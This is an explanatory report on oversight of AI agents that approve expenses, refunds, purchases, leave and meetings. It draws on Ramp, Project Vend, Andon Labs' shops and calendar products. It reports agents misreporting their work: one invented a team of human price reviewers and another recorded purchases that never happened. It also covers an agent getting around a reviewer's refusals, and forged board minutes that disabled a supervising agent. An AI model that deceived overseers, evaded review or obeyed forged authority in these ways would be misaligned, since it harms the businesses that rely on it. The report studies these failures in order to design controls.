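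Suppose that the 20 largest requests average $4,000 and the other 180 average $100:

| Average per day | Reviews all 200 | Reviews the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Large wrong payments stopped | $640 | $1,280 |
| Small wrong payments stopped | $144 | $0 |
| Total stopped | $784 | $1,280 |

When she reviews only the 20 largest requests, she catches a fifth as many errors as when she reviews everything, but stops over 60% more money. Because her catch rate doubles on the shorter list, reviewing it stops more money whenever it holds more than half the value at risk. Here it holds 82%. If the 20 largest requests averaged only $500, they would hold 36%, and she would stop $160 a day by reviewing them, compared with $224 by reviewing everything.

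The result depends on the gap between 80% and 40%. If she were equally careful with 20 requests and with 200, the shorter list would save her time, but she would catch no extra errors. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, while Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18, so an organisation should plant errors in its own requests to measure the gap before relying on one. If attention falls during a session, putting the largest requests first is an easy improvement. The small requests she no longer sees still need a cumulative limit and occasional random checks, especially if employees learn where the cut-off is.

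### Review by a second model

A second model is an obvious candidate to review the first because software doesn't get tired. Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), however long the session had lasted. People stopped only six commands that it would have allowed. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several plans, so this kind of review is spreading beyond programmers.

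*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. Codex can act freely within a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Before it can act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses the action. In an illustrative batch of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three, so a person had to answer three questions instead of reviewing 720 actions.

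Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's human users. It also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent had gone too far, for example by making an irreversible change the user hadn't wanted. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all ordinary requests and still catch most errors, so test cases with known answers are needed to measure how many it catches.

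The reviewer in those April 2026 tests was GPT-5.4 Thinking. Auto-review was also the automated reviewer in the GPT-6 Astra card. Sol sometimes tried to get around its refusals, but Astra never did. OpenAI found that Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3% of runs. That test measured whether the agent obeyed, so it doesn't show how many of Astra's mistakes the reviewer would catch.

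Auto-review judges only requests to cross a boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. If a company has already allowed its agent to use a supplier's website, the reviewer may therefore never see an order placed there. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not guarantee security.

Two similar models may also share an error, because they have learned from much the same text and may read an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Suppose an expense assistant wrongly approves 2% of claims and a second model misses 10% of those errors. If the misses are independent of the reason for the error, 0.2% of claims go through wrongly. But if half of the assistant's errors come from a misreading of the policy that both models share, the second model misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. Then 1.1% of claims go through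 wrongly, more than five times as many, although the second review looks just as thorough in the log.

Anthropic's figures are weak evidence that a reviewing model can share the mistakes of the model it checks. An earlier version of its classifier, itself a Claude model, missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and the real cases may have been harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An expense assistant and its reviewer could make the same mistake if both took "get the team ready for the conference" as permission to spend $4,000.

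One precaution is to withhold the first model's explanations from the second. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, because a persuasive justification could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse at detecting actions that went too far. Automation bias in people is similar and has the same remedy, which is to judge the request before reading the recommendation.

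Using a reviewer model from a different developer may reduce shared errors, but it won't help if both models rely on the same doctored receipt. The reviewer needs evidence that the first assistant didn't supply, such as the card company's record of the transaction or the bank account that the supplier registered last year. Ordinary code can make many of these comparisons. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and large payments to new suppliers seem to need the same review.

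## Expense, refund and purchasing assistants in use

Some companies let an assistant approve employees' expenses without a person looking at each claim. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, sells one such assistant, called Policy Agent. Ramp's documentation describes what the agent checks and which settings customers control.

### How Policy Agent handles a claim

Suppose an employee pays for a $640 hotel stay with her company card and uploads the receipt. Software turns the image into text, and the agent compares the text with the card charge. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent*, which describes a version open to selected customers, the agent assesses every expense in four areas:

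- submission quality, such as whether the receipt is legible and matches the charge
- compliance with the company's policy
- business purpose
- risk, including duplicate claims, signs of fraud, unusual spending and the employee's earlier violations

The agent then recommends approval, review or rejection. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, it recommends approval for expenses that clearly comply with the policy and rejection for clear violations. It recommends review for everything else, including claims that lack context and claims that the policy requires a person to review. Ramp says the agent tends to recommend review when the policy is ambiguous.

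An agent's recommendation becomes an approval only if the company's workflow allows it. For example, a compliant hotel claim between $500 and $1,000 needs no human review if the company lets the agent approve compliant expenses below $1,000, but it goes to a manager if the limit is $500.

| Setting | What the customer can choose |
|---|---|
| Amount | The value below which the agent may approve alone; Ramp's example is $1,000 |
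| Merchant and category | Low-risk merchants or categories that the agent may approve |
| Spending programme, department, role or legal entity | Where automatic approval applies |
| Exclusions | Cards, programmes or single expenses that the agent does not assess |
| Confidence | No setting listed; the agent judges when it is uncertain |

This arrangement is close to a fixed ceiling with a confidence test below it, but the customer sets only the ceiling. A company that wants a more cautious agent has to lower the ceiling or add more cases to its policy that require human review. Ramp's list of common conditions also has no weekly limit on the total the agent can approve on its own, so only some other limit, such as the one on the employee's card, would stop a run of $480 claims.

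Automatic approval may already be on for new businesses that keep Ramp's standard workflows, while Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent* has companies with custom workflows start in review-only mode. An administrator can hide the agent's recommendations from ordinary reviewers, but the agent can still approve expenses. A company that hides them to test the agent could therefore be paying claims that only the agent has approved. Policy Agent runs only on live expenses, so Ramp tells customers to route test claims to a person.

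The agent applies a shorter, structured version of the company's policy, which software generates from the document employees read. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the software can add rules from the company's travel settings when the original lacks them. Later edits to the agent's version don't change the employees' copy. If an administrator raised the hotel limit from $250 to $300 a night only in the agent's version, the agent would approve stays that the published policy forbids.

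Ramp's *Update your policy on the fly during expense review* explains that when an administrator approves an expense the agent marked as out of policy, she can choose "Policy is wrong" and edit the policy immediately. Other reviewers can only propose edits. This makes it easy to fix a bad rule, but it also lets someone who wants to clear one awkward claim loosen the rule for every later one.

Ramp also lets a manager work through her approval queue by talking to a general-purpose assistant. An instruction file that appears to be Ramp's, copied on another site, tells the assistant to list the pending items with their amounts and ask whether to approve them all or go through them one at a time. If she chooses all, the assistant asks her to confirm once, then approves each item. She could approve fourteen items with a single "yes", and the approval log would probably not show how long she looked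 at each.

### What a low correction rate means

Reviewers can override any of Policy Agent's decisions, and Ramp logs each override with the agent's reasons and the version of the policy it used. The share of decisions overridden may be lower than the agent's error rate, because people have little reason to reopen a claim that the software has already approved. For example, if the agent approves 1,000 claims in a month and people later reverse three, the override rate is 0.3%. If 20 of those claims were wrongly approved, the error rate is 2%, and people found only 15% of the errors.

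Comparing the agent's error rate with that of the old process can also mislead, because the agent may handle only the easier claims. Suppose managers used to approve every claim and got 2% wrong, and the agent now approves the easiest 70% and gets 0.5% wrong. The agent appears four times as accurate, but it is worse than the managers if they got only 0.3% of those easy claims wrong. To find out, the company would have to send a random share of the easy claims to careful reviewers and compare the error rates of the two groups.

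Ramp recommends showing the agent's full assessment to all reviewers because it says this "drives significantly more compliant reviewer behavior". It gives no figure and cites no outside check. The phrase could mean that reviewers enforce the policy better, or that they agree with the agent more often, as the radiologists did with their supposed AI product.

### Project Vend's first month

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, covers about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. The part of its instructions that Anthropic published included a goal of making a profit, a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and advice against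 orders much larger than the storage space, but no minimum price or maximum discount.

Claudius lost money running a shop whose customers were Anthropic employees. They talked it into giving them discount codes and then into cutting other people's prices to match. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's net worth fell most steeply when it bought many of them to sell at a loss. Anthropic charts the decline but does not state a total. Claudius also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15.

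Claudius's discounts show how small concessions add up. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and when one of them pointed out that they were 99% of its customers, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. If an item cost the shop $8 and normally sold for $10, the discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. Nobody reviewing a single sale would have worried about 50 cents, but almost every customer was eligible for the discount.

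### Procedures and a supervising agent

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, came out in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, both long since superseded. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect a customer's money before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it always had to check with a person before buying.

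Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, including researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

The other main change was a supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could fall below a 50% margin. Anthropic reports these changes after Seymour's arrival:

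| Concession to customers | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

The total cost of discounts and refunds can rise even when discounts fall. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $10 and ten refunds of $50 in a month, at a cost of $1,500. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, and the cost rises to $1,700. Anthropic does not publish the amounts behind its percentages, but it notes that refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, and it suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour. It adds that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

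The before-and-after figures can't isolate Seymour's contribution. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period without clearly separating the phases, and its employees were growing tired of haggling. A fairer test would have been to run two similar shops at the same time, one with a supervisor and one without.

Seymour also approved a contract that set no limit on how much the shop could lose. An engineer proposed to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January. At 65 cents a pound, the contract appeared to be worth $260, but the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and receive the difference if it fell. At $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $540. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A review threshold applied only to the $260 would not have accounted for how much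 the shop could lose.

### Limits on refunds, credits and discounts

Requiring a person to make the final purchase protected these shops from some bad orders. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in various offices, with over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. At one of them, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to place it. Human review also stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend.

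Almost anyone would notice a $5 MacBook, so these cases give little evidence of whether the same reviewer would notice an order for twice as much coffee as the office drinks.

A check on purchases does not stop an agent from giving away value in other forms. One of the vending agents told a customer that he could buy $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer then asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit and let him pay the $1,000 out of it. The shop now owed him nearly $49,000 in goods, but a limit on payments to suppliers would not have applied because no money had left the shop.

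A refund assistant needs a single budget for refunds, credits, discounts and free items. If each has its own limit, or only one has a limit, an agent that tries to please customers can switch from one to another, much as Seymour did.

The natural hard cap on a refund is what the customer paid for the order, minus any earlier refunds and credits on it. The review threshold can also depend on the customer's history. Suppose a shop lets its assistant refund up to $50 an order and $100 a customer over 90 days without review. A customer who asks for $40 back on each of three orders within that period receives the first two refunds at once, but the third goes to a person because it would bring her total to $120.

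Past refunds are imperfect evidence of dishonesty. Someone who has reported five missing parcels may be cheating, or may live in a building where thieves take parcels from the lobby. When a customer has a long refund history, it seems better to have a person review the request than to refuse it automatically. The assistant also has to know who is asking, and the case of the MacBook buyer showed how easily an agent can get that wrong.

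Andon Labs staff handled refunds for the company's vending machines manually. When they were slow to respond one evening, the supervising agent at one site wrote increasingly frantic notes about a payment crisis and created many pointless tasks. An assistant that has to wait for an approver needs something sensible to do in the meantime, such as telling the customer when to expect an answer.

### Forged authority in two newsrooms

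Anthropic and Andon Labs also let journalists try to break the system. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal describes three weeks with Claudius in her newsroom in late 2025, in an account republished by To Vima. The first version stopped charging for goods when a reporter told it to, citing an invented company rule. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

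The second version, supervised by Seymour, refused price cuts and special orders for a time. A reporter then produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's approval powers and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed the minutes to Seymour, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again. The second agent added no protection because it judged the forgery from the same evidence as the first. Ordinary code that accepted changes to Seymour's authority only from a named administrator's account would have ignored the minutes.

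Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, an automated summary and a weak source, adds that Claudius began with $1,000 and later had permission to place orders of up to $80 on its own. If that is right, a person probably approved the PlayStation, which costs several times as much. People who approve purchases in a trial like this may be lenient because they want to see what the agent will do.

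About 25 Fortune journalists tried a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. This may be progress, but the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, which a model can refuse without recognising a forgery.

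Vendo did worse with the workload. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Under a cumulative limit, an agent whose notes show $2,000 of purchases that never happened will refuse requests that fit within the limit, and one whose notes omit real purchases will overspend. The running total therefore has to come from the payment system, not the agent's notes.

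### Purchases triggered by a price

A consumer can also tell an assistant to buy something when its price falls to a chosen level. This is a standing approval, but a price limit alone doesn't account for delivery charges or whether the item is new. Suppose she is willing to pay $180 for a coffee machine. One shop cuts its price to $175 but charges $12 for delivery, for a total of $187. Another offers a reconditioned machine for $150. Both listed prices are below her limit, so either would trigger a purchase she might not want.

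Stripe's *Agentic payments for marketplaces* proposes a way to handle such details, using the example of a smart fridge that buys groceries. Ordinary code checks the final checkout against the household's policy, which covers the seller, the items and quantities, the total, the delivery terms, any substitutions and the budget already spent. The code then approves the purchase, asks for the household's approval, or denies it. With a $180 limit on the total, the $187 machine would fail the check, and the agent could look for another seller or ask for an exception. Stripe presents this as a design and reports no results from households.

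Price triggers also tend to fire together. Someone who sets ten of them over a year, each for up to $180, may expect one or two purchases in a typical month. On a big sale day, all ten prices could drop in the same afternoon, and she would owe up to $1,800, even though she had chosen every item and price herself. A cumulative limit of $400 a month would stop the assistant after two $180 purchases, but it would have bought whichever items dropped in price first rather than the ones she most wanted. When several triggers fire at once, the assistant should show her the whole list instead.

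### A shop and a café

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in April 2026, when its agent Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened a shop in San Francisco named Andon Market. Luna's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The founders signed the lease themselves, which was the largest commitment in the business. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the terms as three years at $7,500 a month, a total of $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's spending limit.

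Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a New York Times report, says the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Early costs probably account for part of that, and many new shops with human managers also lose money, so the figure is weak evidence about Luna's judgement without similar shops for comparison. The single cap on the whole budget did not control the pace of spending. Monthly limits would have forced someone to look at the accounts sooner.

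Luna also approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna immediately offered to send it through the payment app Venmo, and only its lack of a Venmo account prevented the payment.

Luna, an AI store manager, eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). An agent could forget a spending limit in the same way if the limit exists only in its notes.

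At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, a Gemini-based agent called Mona had a budget of just over $21,000. By May, less than $5,000 remained and the café had made $5,700 in sales, though *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

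An Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgets its earlier orders once they drop out of the limited text the model can process at once. These orders may all have cost too little to reach a review threshold. A cap on value would not have caught the gloves either, but a simple comparison with the stock on the shelf might have.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day on prices, orders and schedules, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Luna therefore decides for itself when to ask. Its account is weak evidence of what happens, because agents can give false accounts of human review. One of Andon Labs' vending agents told one of the company's employees that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change, and named four people, none of whom existed.

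### What developers and companies disclose

Outsiders depend mostly on an assistant's developer to learn how its approvals work. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, collects these disclosures. Its entry for *ChatGPT Agent* records that the user must give input for certain tasks, such as checking out a basket, must watch the agent during sensitive tasks, and can pause or stop it at any time. It also records that the agent can sometimes go ahead if the user does not answer a request for feedback. The entry gives no spending limit, per purchase or in total.

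The entry lists "None found" under known incidents. The product may be very safe, or users may have returned mistaken purchases without telling anyone. Project Vend's failures are well known partly because hundreds of people were trying to cause them and enjoyed reporting the results. An ordinary company has no such group of people, and it has good reasons not to disclose a bad payment.

Surveys can capture some of these unreported cases. In *How to set spending controls for AI agents*, Ramp cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 65% of enterprises running AI agents had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Of the enterprises that had an incident, 35% reported direct financial losses, or about 23% of all enterprises running agents. Ramp sells the controls that such a result would encourage companies to buy. An "agent-related incident"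 could also be a data leak or a runaway computing bill rather than an unwanted purchase. Neither percentage shows how many companies let agents commit money without review, which would matter most here.

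## Salary, leave and calendar assistants in use

Comparing a single amount with a limit works tolerably for a refund but badly for a pay rise or a regular meeting, because the request shows only the first payment or meeting. The $200-a-month rise from the earlier examples costs $7,200 over three years, or $8,640 if employer taxes and pension contributions add 20%. Later percentage rises also apply to the extra $200, so at 3% a year the $7,200 becomes about $7,420.

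A weekly 45-minute meeting of eight people takes 156 hours of staff time over 26 weeks, or $12,480 at an illustrative $80 an hour. Each meeting costs $480, so an assistant with a $500 review threshold could book the whole series without asking anyone if it checks each meeting separately.

A rule that counts the whole commitment avoids this, but a pay rise has no end date, so the organisation has to choose a period to count, such as three years or the average time its employees stay. A $750 threshold on three-year cost equals about $21 a month, so a person would have to review nearly every pay rise. That seems right, because an employer normally needs an employee's agreement to reverse a rise. For a meeting series with no end date, the software can count a full year of meetings or refuse to create the series.

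Hours are harder to price than salaries. The $80 hourly rate would suit someone who costs her employer $120,000 a year and works 1,500 hours, but the employer pays her whether or not she attends the meeting. The employer's real loss is the work she would otherwise have done, which might be worth little in a quiet week and a great deal before a deadline. Pricing by salary also makes junior employees' time look cheap. With eight people at $40 an hour, the series costs $6,240 but takes the same 156 hours.

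Limits on time are therefore better stated in hours and converted to money only for comparison with other spending. A limit on the total hours also needs a limit per person. Each attendee spends only 19.5 hours in the series, but someone in five such series spends almost four hours a week in them.

### Limits that suit time

An organisation might let an assistant book a meeting alone if it meets all of these conditions:

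| Property | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Duration | Up to 60 minutes |
| Attendees | Up to four |
| Recurrence | Up to four meetings, with an end date |
| Notice | At least one working day |
| Working hours | Within each attendee's own hours, in her own time zone |
| Protected periods | No overlap with leave, school runs or time set aside for concentrated work |
| Outsiders | No date promised to anyone outside the organisation |

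The eight-person series is within the duration limit but exceeds the limits on attendees and recurrence. An assistant could avoid the recurrence limit by sending 26 separate invitations, so the software should group meetings that have similar attendees and purposes. A cumulative limit, such as two hours of new regular meetings per person per week, would catch much of what the grouping misses.

Most of these limits work best as review thresholds, but booking over someone's leave should have a hard cap. Requests for a colleague's time also need a different approver from requests for money. Before an assistant books a meeting in a colleague's protected hour, the colleague has to agree to give up the hour, because the assistant's user can confirm only that she wants the meeting.

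Ordinary code can apply several of the limits before the model sees any options. *MASBench* (2026), a test of groups of agents, does this in its scheduling task. It marks midnight to 7 a.m. as sleep and noon to 2 p.m. as lunch, and removes both from the available slots. This design is sensible for a product, but it prevents the test from measuring whether an agent would avoid scheduling over someone's lunch if the slot were open.

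Promises to outsiders need more judgement. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that schedules invited speakers and whose instructions give examples of replies to flag for the organiser. A speaker who can come only on 1 September, a date already under discussion, needs no decision. If a speaker asks to move to May, proposes a colleague as a substitute or can confirm only the day before, the agent has to ask the organiser what to do. These triggers depend on the kind of change and ignore its size. (Whether an assistant's promise binds its user is a separate legal question.)

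### Tentative holds and accepted invitations

A tentative hold keeps a slot free while people decide. An accepted invitation tells the organiser that someone will attend, and others start to plan around it. The cost of cancelling rises accordingly:

| State of the eight-person meeting | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|
| Hold on the organiser's own calendar | A few seconds to delete it |
| Hold on all eight calendars | Little, though people may have turned down other uses of the slot |
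| Invitation that all eight have accepted | About $53 if each spends five minutes rearranging her day, plus anything she gave up to attend |
| Accepted meeting with an outside guest | The same, plus the guest's travel and some goodwill |

Holds can still waste a lot of time. An assistant that holds five alternative slots for this meeting blocks 30 working hours when the meeting needs only six. Each hold should expire, like a reservation against a budget, and the assistant should release the other four slots as soon as people choose one.

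*AuthorityLens* (2026), which analyses what agents have authority to do, lists seven separate calendar outcomes. Sending someone an invitation does not mean she has accepted it, and cancelling one occurrence of a series must leave the others in place. Permission to see when a colleague is busy does not include seeing what she is doing. A log that records only "calendar updated" does not capture these distinctions. An organisation could give an assistant some calendar powers and withhold others, for example by letting it place holds but not accept invitations.

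### What Google's and Microsoft's assistants do alone

Google's assistant, Gemini, can create, move and cancel calendar events but cannot invite people to them, according to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*. It can therefore fill its user's day but cannot book more of her colleagues' time this way. It can disrupt existing plans more freely, because a user can tell it to cancel her next meeting with a named person. She can undo most changes afterwards, but she cannot recall an email that has already notified the guests.

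For group meetings, Gemini suggests times that suit everyone and the organiser selects one. It offers no suggestions for events longer than eight hours or with "too many attendees", and Google does not say how many is too many. The organiser can still book such a meeting by hand, so these limits on the feature don't restrict anyone's authority.

A user can also offer several meeting times by email. When a recipient books one, a calendar event appears and all the guests receive invitations, according to Google's *Suggest times to meet with Gemini in Gmail*. By sending the email, the user approves all the offered times in advance, and the recipient decides which one becomes a commitment.

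Microsoft goes further by letting a user tell its assistant, Copilot, to "always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free", according to its *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot*. Once she confirms the rule, Copilot accepts these invitations without asking, and she can look up its recent actions or delete the rule. She can narrow a rule by person, subject, keyword or time window, but the documentation mentions no cap on hours, attendees or recurrence. If her manager sends the 26-week series and her calendar is free, the rule covers it.

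If all eight attendees had such rules, the meeting would take up 156 hours of their time without any of them deciding to attend. Automatic refusals carry a different risk. A rule that declines any invitation that conflicts with an existing meeting would turn down a board meeting because of a weekly coffee.

Microsoft planned to release these automatic replies worldwide between late January and early March 2026, and administrators did not need to change anything, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reposts the company's notice. Employees may therefore have had this form of standing approval before their employers considered limiting it.

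Copilot can also move a meeting when a later booking clashes with it, if the user has turned the option on for that event or series. The user can limit the new time to certain days and hours, and Copilot picks the free time nearest to the original.

| Property | Limit on automatic rescheduling |
|---|---|
| Attendees | One person besides the user |
| Duration | Five hours |
| Recurrence | At least monthly, and not on a fixed date of the month |
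| Automatic moves | Five per event |
| Attempts to find a free time | Five |

Copilot can move an event at most five times in total, because Microsoft reasons that an event moved that often is probably not a priority. Copilot stops managing a meeting if a third person joins or the other attendee declines. It also ignores clashes with events marked as tentative, so these do not displace a firm meeting until someone confirms them.

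The other attendee has less protection, because she receives an ordinary update with no indication that Copilot, rather than the user, moved the meeting. The cap also applies to each event separately, so a manager with ten one-to-one meetings could cause 50 automatic changes to her team's calendars.

Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, asks for permission before sensitive actions and can show a preview of a meeting before booking it. The user can choose "Approve All" to allow every pending action at once, or "Don't ask again" to skip the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. The documentation doesn't define "similar". A user who selects this option for a half-hour chat with one colleague might not expect it to cover a weekly meeting of eight people. A side panel lists the approvals given this way, which makes them easier to review. In the preview release for personal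 accounts, Microsoft makes users responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf.

Unlike these products, OpenAI's Operator had to ask before deleting any calendar event. A Microsoft user can have Copilot remove cancelled meetings without asking, though this does little harm because the organiser has already called them off.

### Leave requests and pay changes

Much of a leave decision is arithmetic, so it looks easy to automate. Code can check how many days of leave an employee has left, how much notice she gave and how many colleagues will be away. The agent Luna approved time off until its shop had no staff. It either lacked a minimum staffing rule or failed to apply one.

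Suppose a team of eight needs at least five people at work, and two are already away on a given day. The assistant can approve one more request. If two requests arrive together, it has to reserve the last leave slot for one before considering the other, as a ledger reserves money. The second request should go to a manager, who may know someone willing to swap.

An assistant can reasonably approve clear leave requests and send every possible refusal to a person. An employee who gets her dates has little to complain about, but a refusal may breach an entitlement to leave or overlook a reason that the form had no field for. Revoking approved leave should also require a person's review, since the employee may have paid for flights.

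An assistant for pay changes should normally only prepare the request. HR systems such as Workday let an employer configure the chain of approvals for a change in pay, and a conversational assistant such as IBM's internal AskHR gives staff another way to reach HR processes. The safeguard is the approval chain, and asking the user to confirm a request in the chat does not replace it if the employer's configuration lets the request skip the usual approvers.

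The approver should see the old salary, the new one, whether the amounts are monthly or annual, the start date, and the cost over the chosen time span. If an assistant enters a $200 annual rise in a monthly field, the employer pays an extra $2,400 a year instead of $200. At $200 a month, a start date six months in the past adds $1,200 to the next payslip. Software can flag both problems if someone has programmed it to check for them.

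Pay rises also need a cumulative limit. If 30 managers each get approval for a $200 monthly rise, the organisation has committed $216,000 over three years, even though no single request looks unusual. The running total has to count rises from the day of approval, because they may not appear in payroll for weeks.

### Tests of scheduling agents

Choosing between clashing meetings is hard for an assistant because users rarely write down their priorities. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices with ten synthetic users over a simulated year. In each of 104 rounds per user, the model saw five overlapping events, accepted one and learned whether it had chosen correctly.

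GPT-5 chose the wrong event in 35% of rounds. Guessing would have been wrong 80% of the time, so the model had learned something about what matters at work, but it improved little over the year. A smaller model trained for the task, with a written memory of the user's priorities, had an error rate 55% lower than the strongest alternative. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The test also required a choice every time, whereas an assistant in use could ask about the clashes it finds difficult, and its error rate on the rest might be much lower.

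*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find meeting times that suit several people. It gave each of five agents a private calendar and had them arrange five meetings, each for three people, by exchanging messages. Seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, while a simple program scheduled all of them. The program has each participant send the organiser a penalty score for every slot, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total.

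The program's weakness is that everyone reveals how easily each part of their day can be moved. Another program that protected privacy more strictly scheduled fewer than half of the meetings. The language models fell between the two programs, and more conversation did not reliably improve their results.

*CalBench* is unusual in scoring disruption to other people's time. Moving an earlier meeting carries a penalty of one point for each affected calendar, and moving an errand carries a penalty of one to three points in the harder version. In that version, GPT-5.4 Mini caused about 1.5 points of avoidable disruption per game, against 0.24 for the best model. Only 6% of its messages mentioned its own penalties or constraints, compared with 29% for the other models, so its partners had little basis for sharing the burden fairly. An organisation could use the same points to set a weekly limit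 on the disruption an assistant may cause, though Zou and colleagues did not test such a limit.

An assistant can also book a meeting at a time that suits its user poorly. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an agent negotiated meeting times with another person's agent, whose preferences were the reverse of its user's. The four models nearly always agreed on a time, but on average its value to the user was below the midpoint of what the user could have got. In one case GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar, and the meeting clashed with another. Telling the agents to push harder for the user helped GPT-5.4 most and GPT-4.1 hardly at all.

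The averages are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that Gemini 3 Flash achieved a good outcome and followed a careful process in 90% of calendar tasks. Different instructions may explain the discrepancy. A colleague who always gets the best slot for her boss may also be a poor example for an assistant to follow. Microsoft partly acknowledges this when it notes that some relationships call for compromise.

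Time zones cause errors of a more mechanical kind. *TCP* (2025) describes a model that read "CET", which is one hour ahead of UTC, as summer time, which is two hours ahead. It therefore started a worker an hour too early and reported that a project would finish at 13:00 GMT instead of 14:00. In another example, the model converted the time zone correctly but scheduled a task for 22:00 on 20 October, two hours before the earliest permitted start.

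Clock changes are harder still. When clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m., and when they go back, some clock times occur twice. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) found that, on 500 realistic questions of this kind, GPT-5-nano gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 58%. Both are small models and could not call a calendar program, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants, but it does support leaving date arithmetic to ordinary code.

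None of these studies gives an assistant a limit on hours, attendees or recurrence and then measures whether the assistant keeps to it, and no other published test of that kind has been found. In Yan's research on permissions, participants set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, but they had no rule for committing time.

A useful test would ask the assistant to book 65 minutes when its limit is 60, or to invite a mailing list with 40 members when its limit is four people. It should also include a short recurring meeting with no end date, and a slot that falls within working hours in London but not in Singapore.

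### European law on pay and employment decisions

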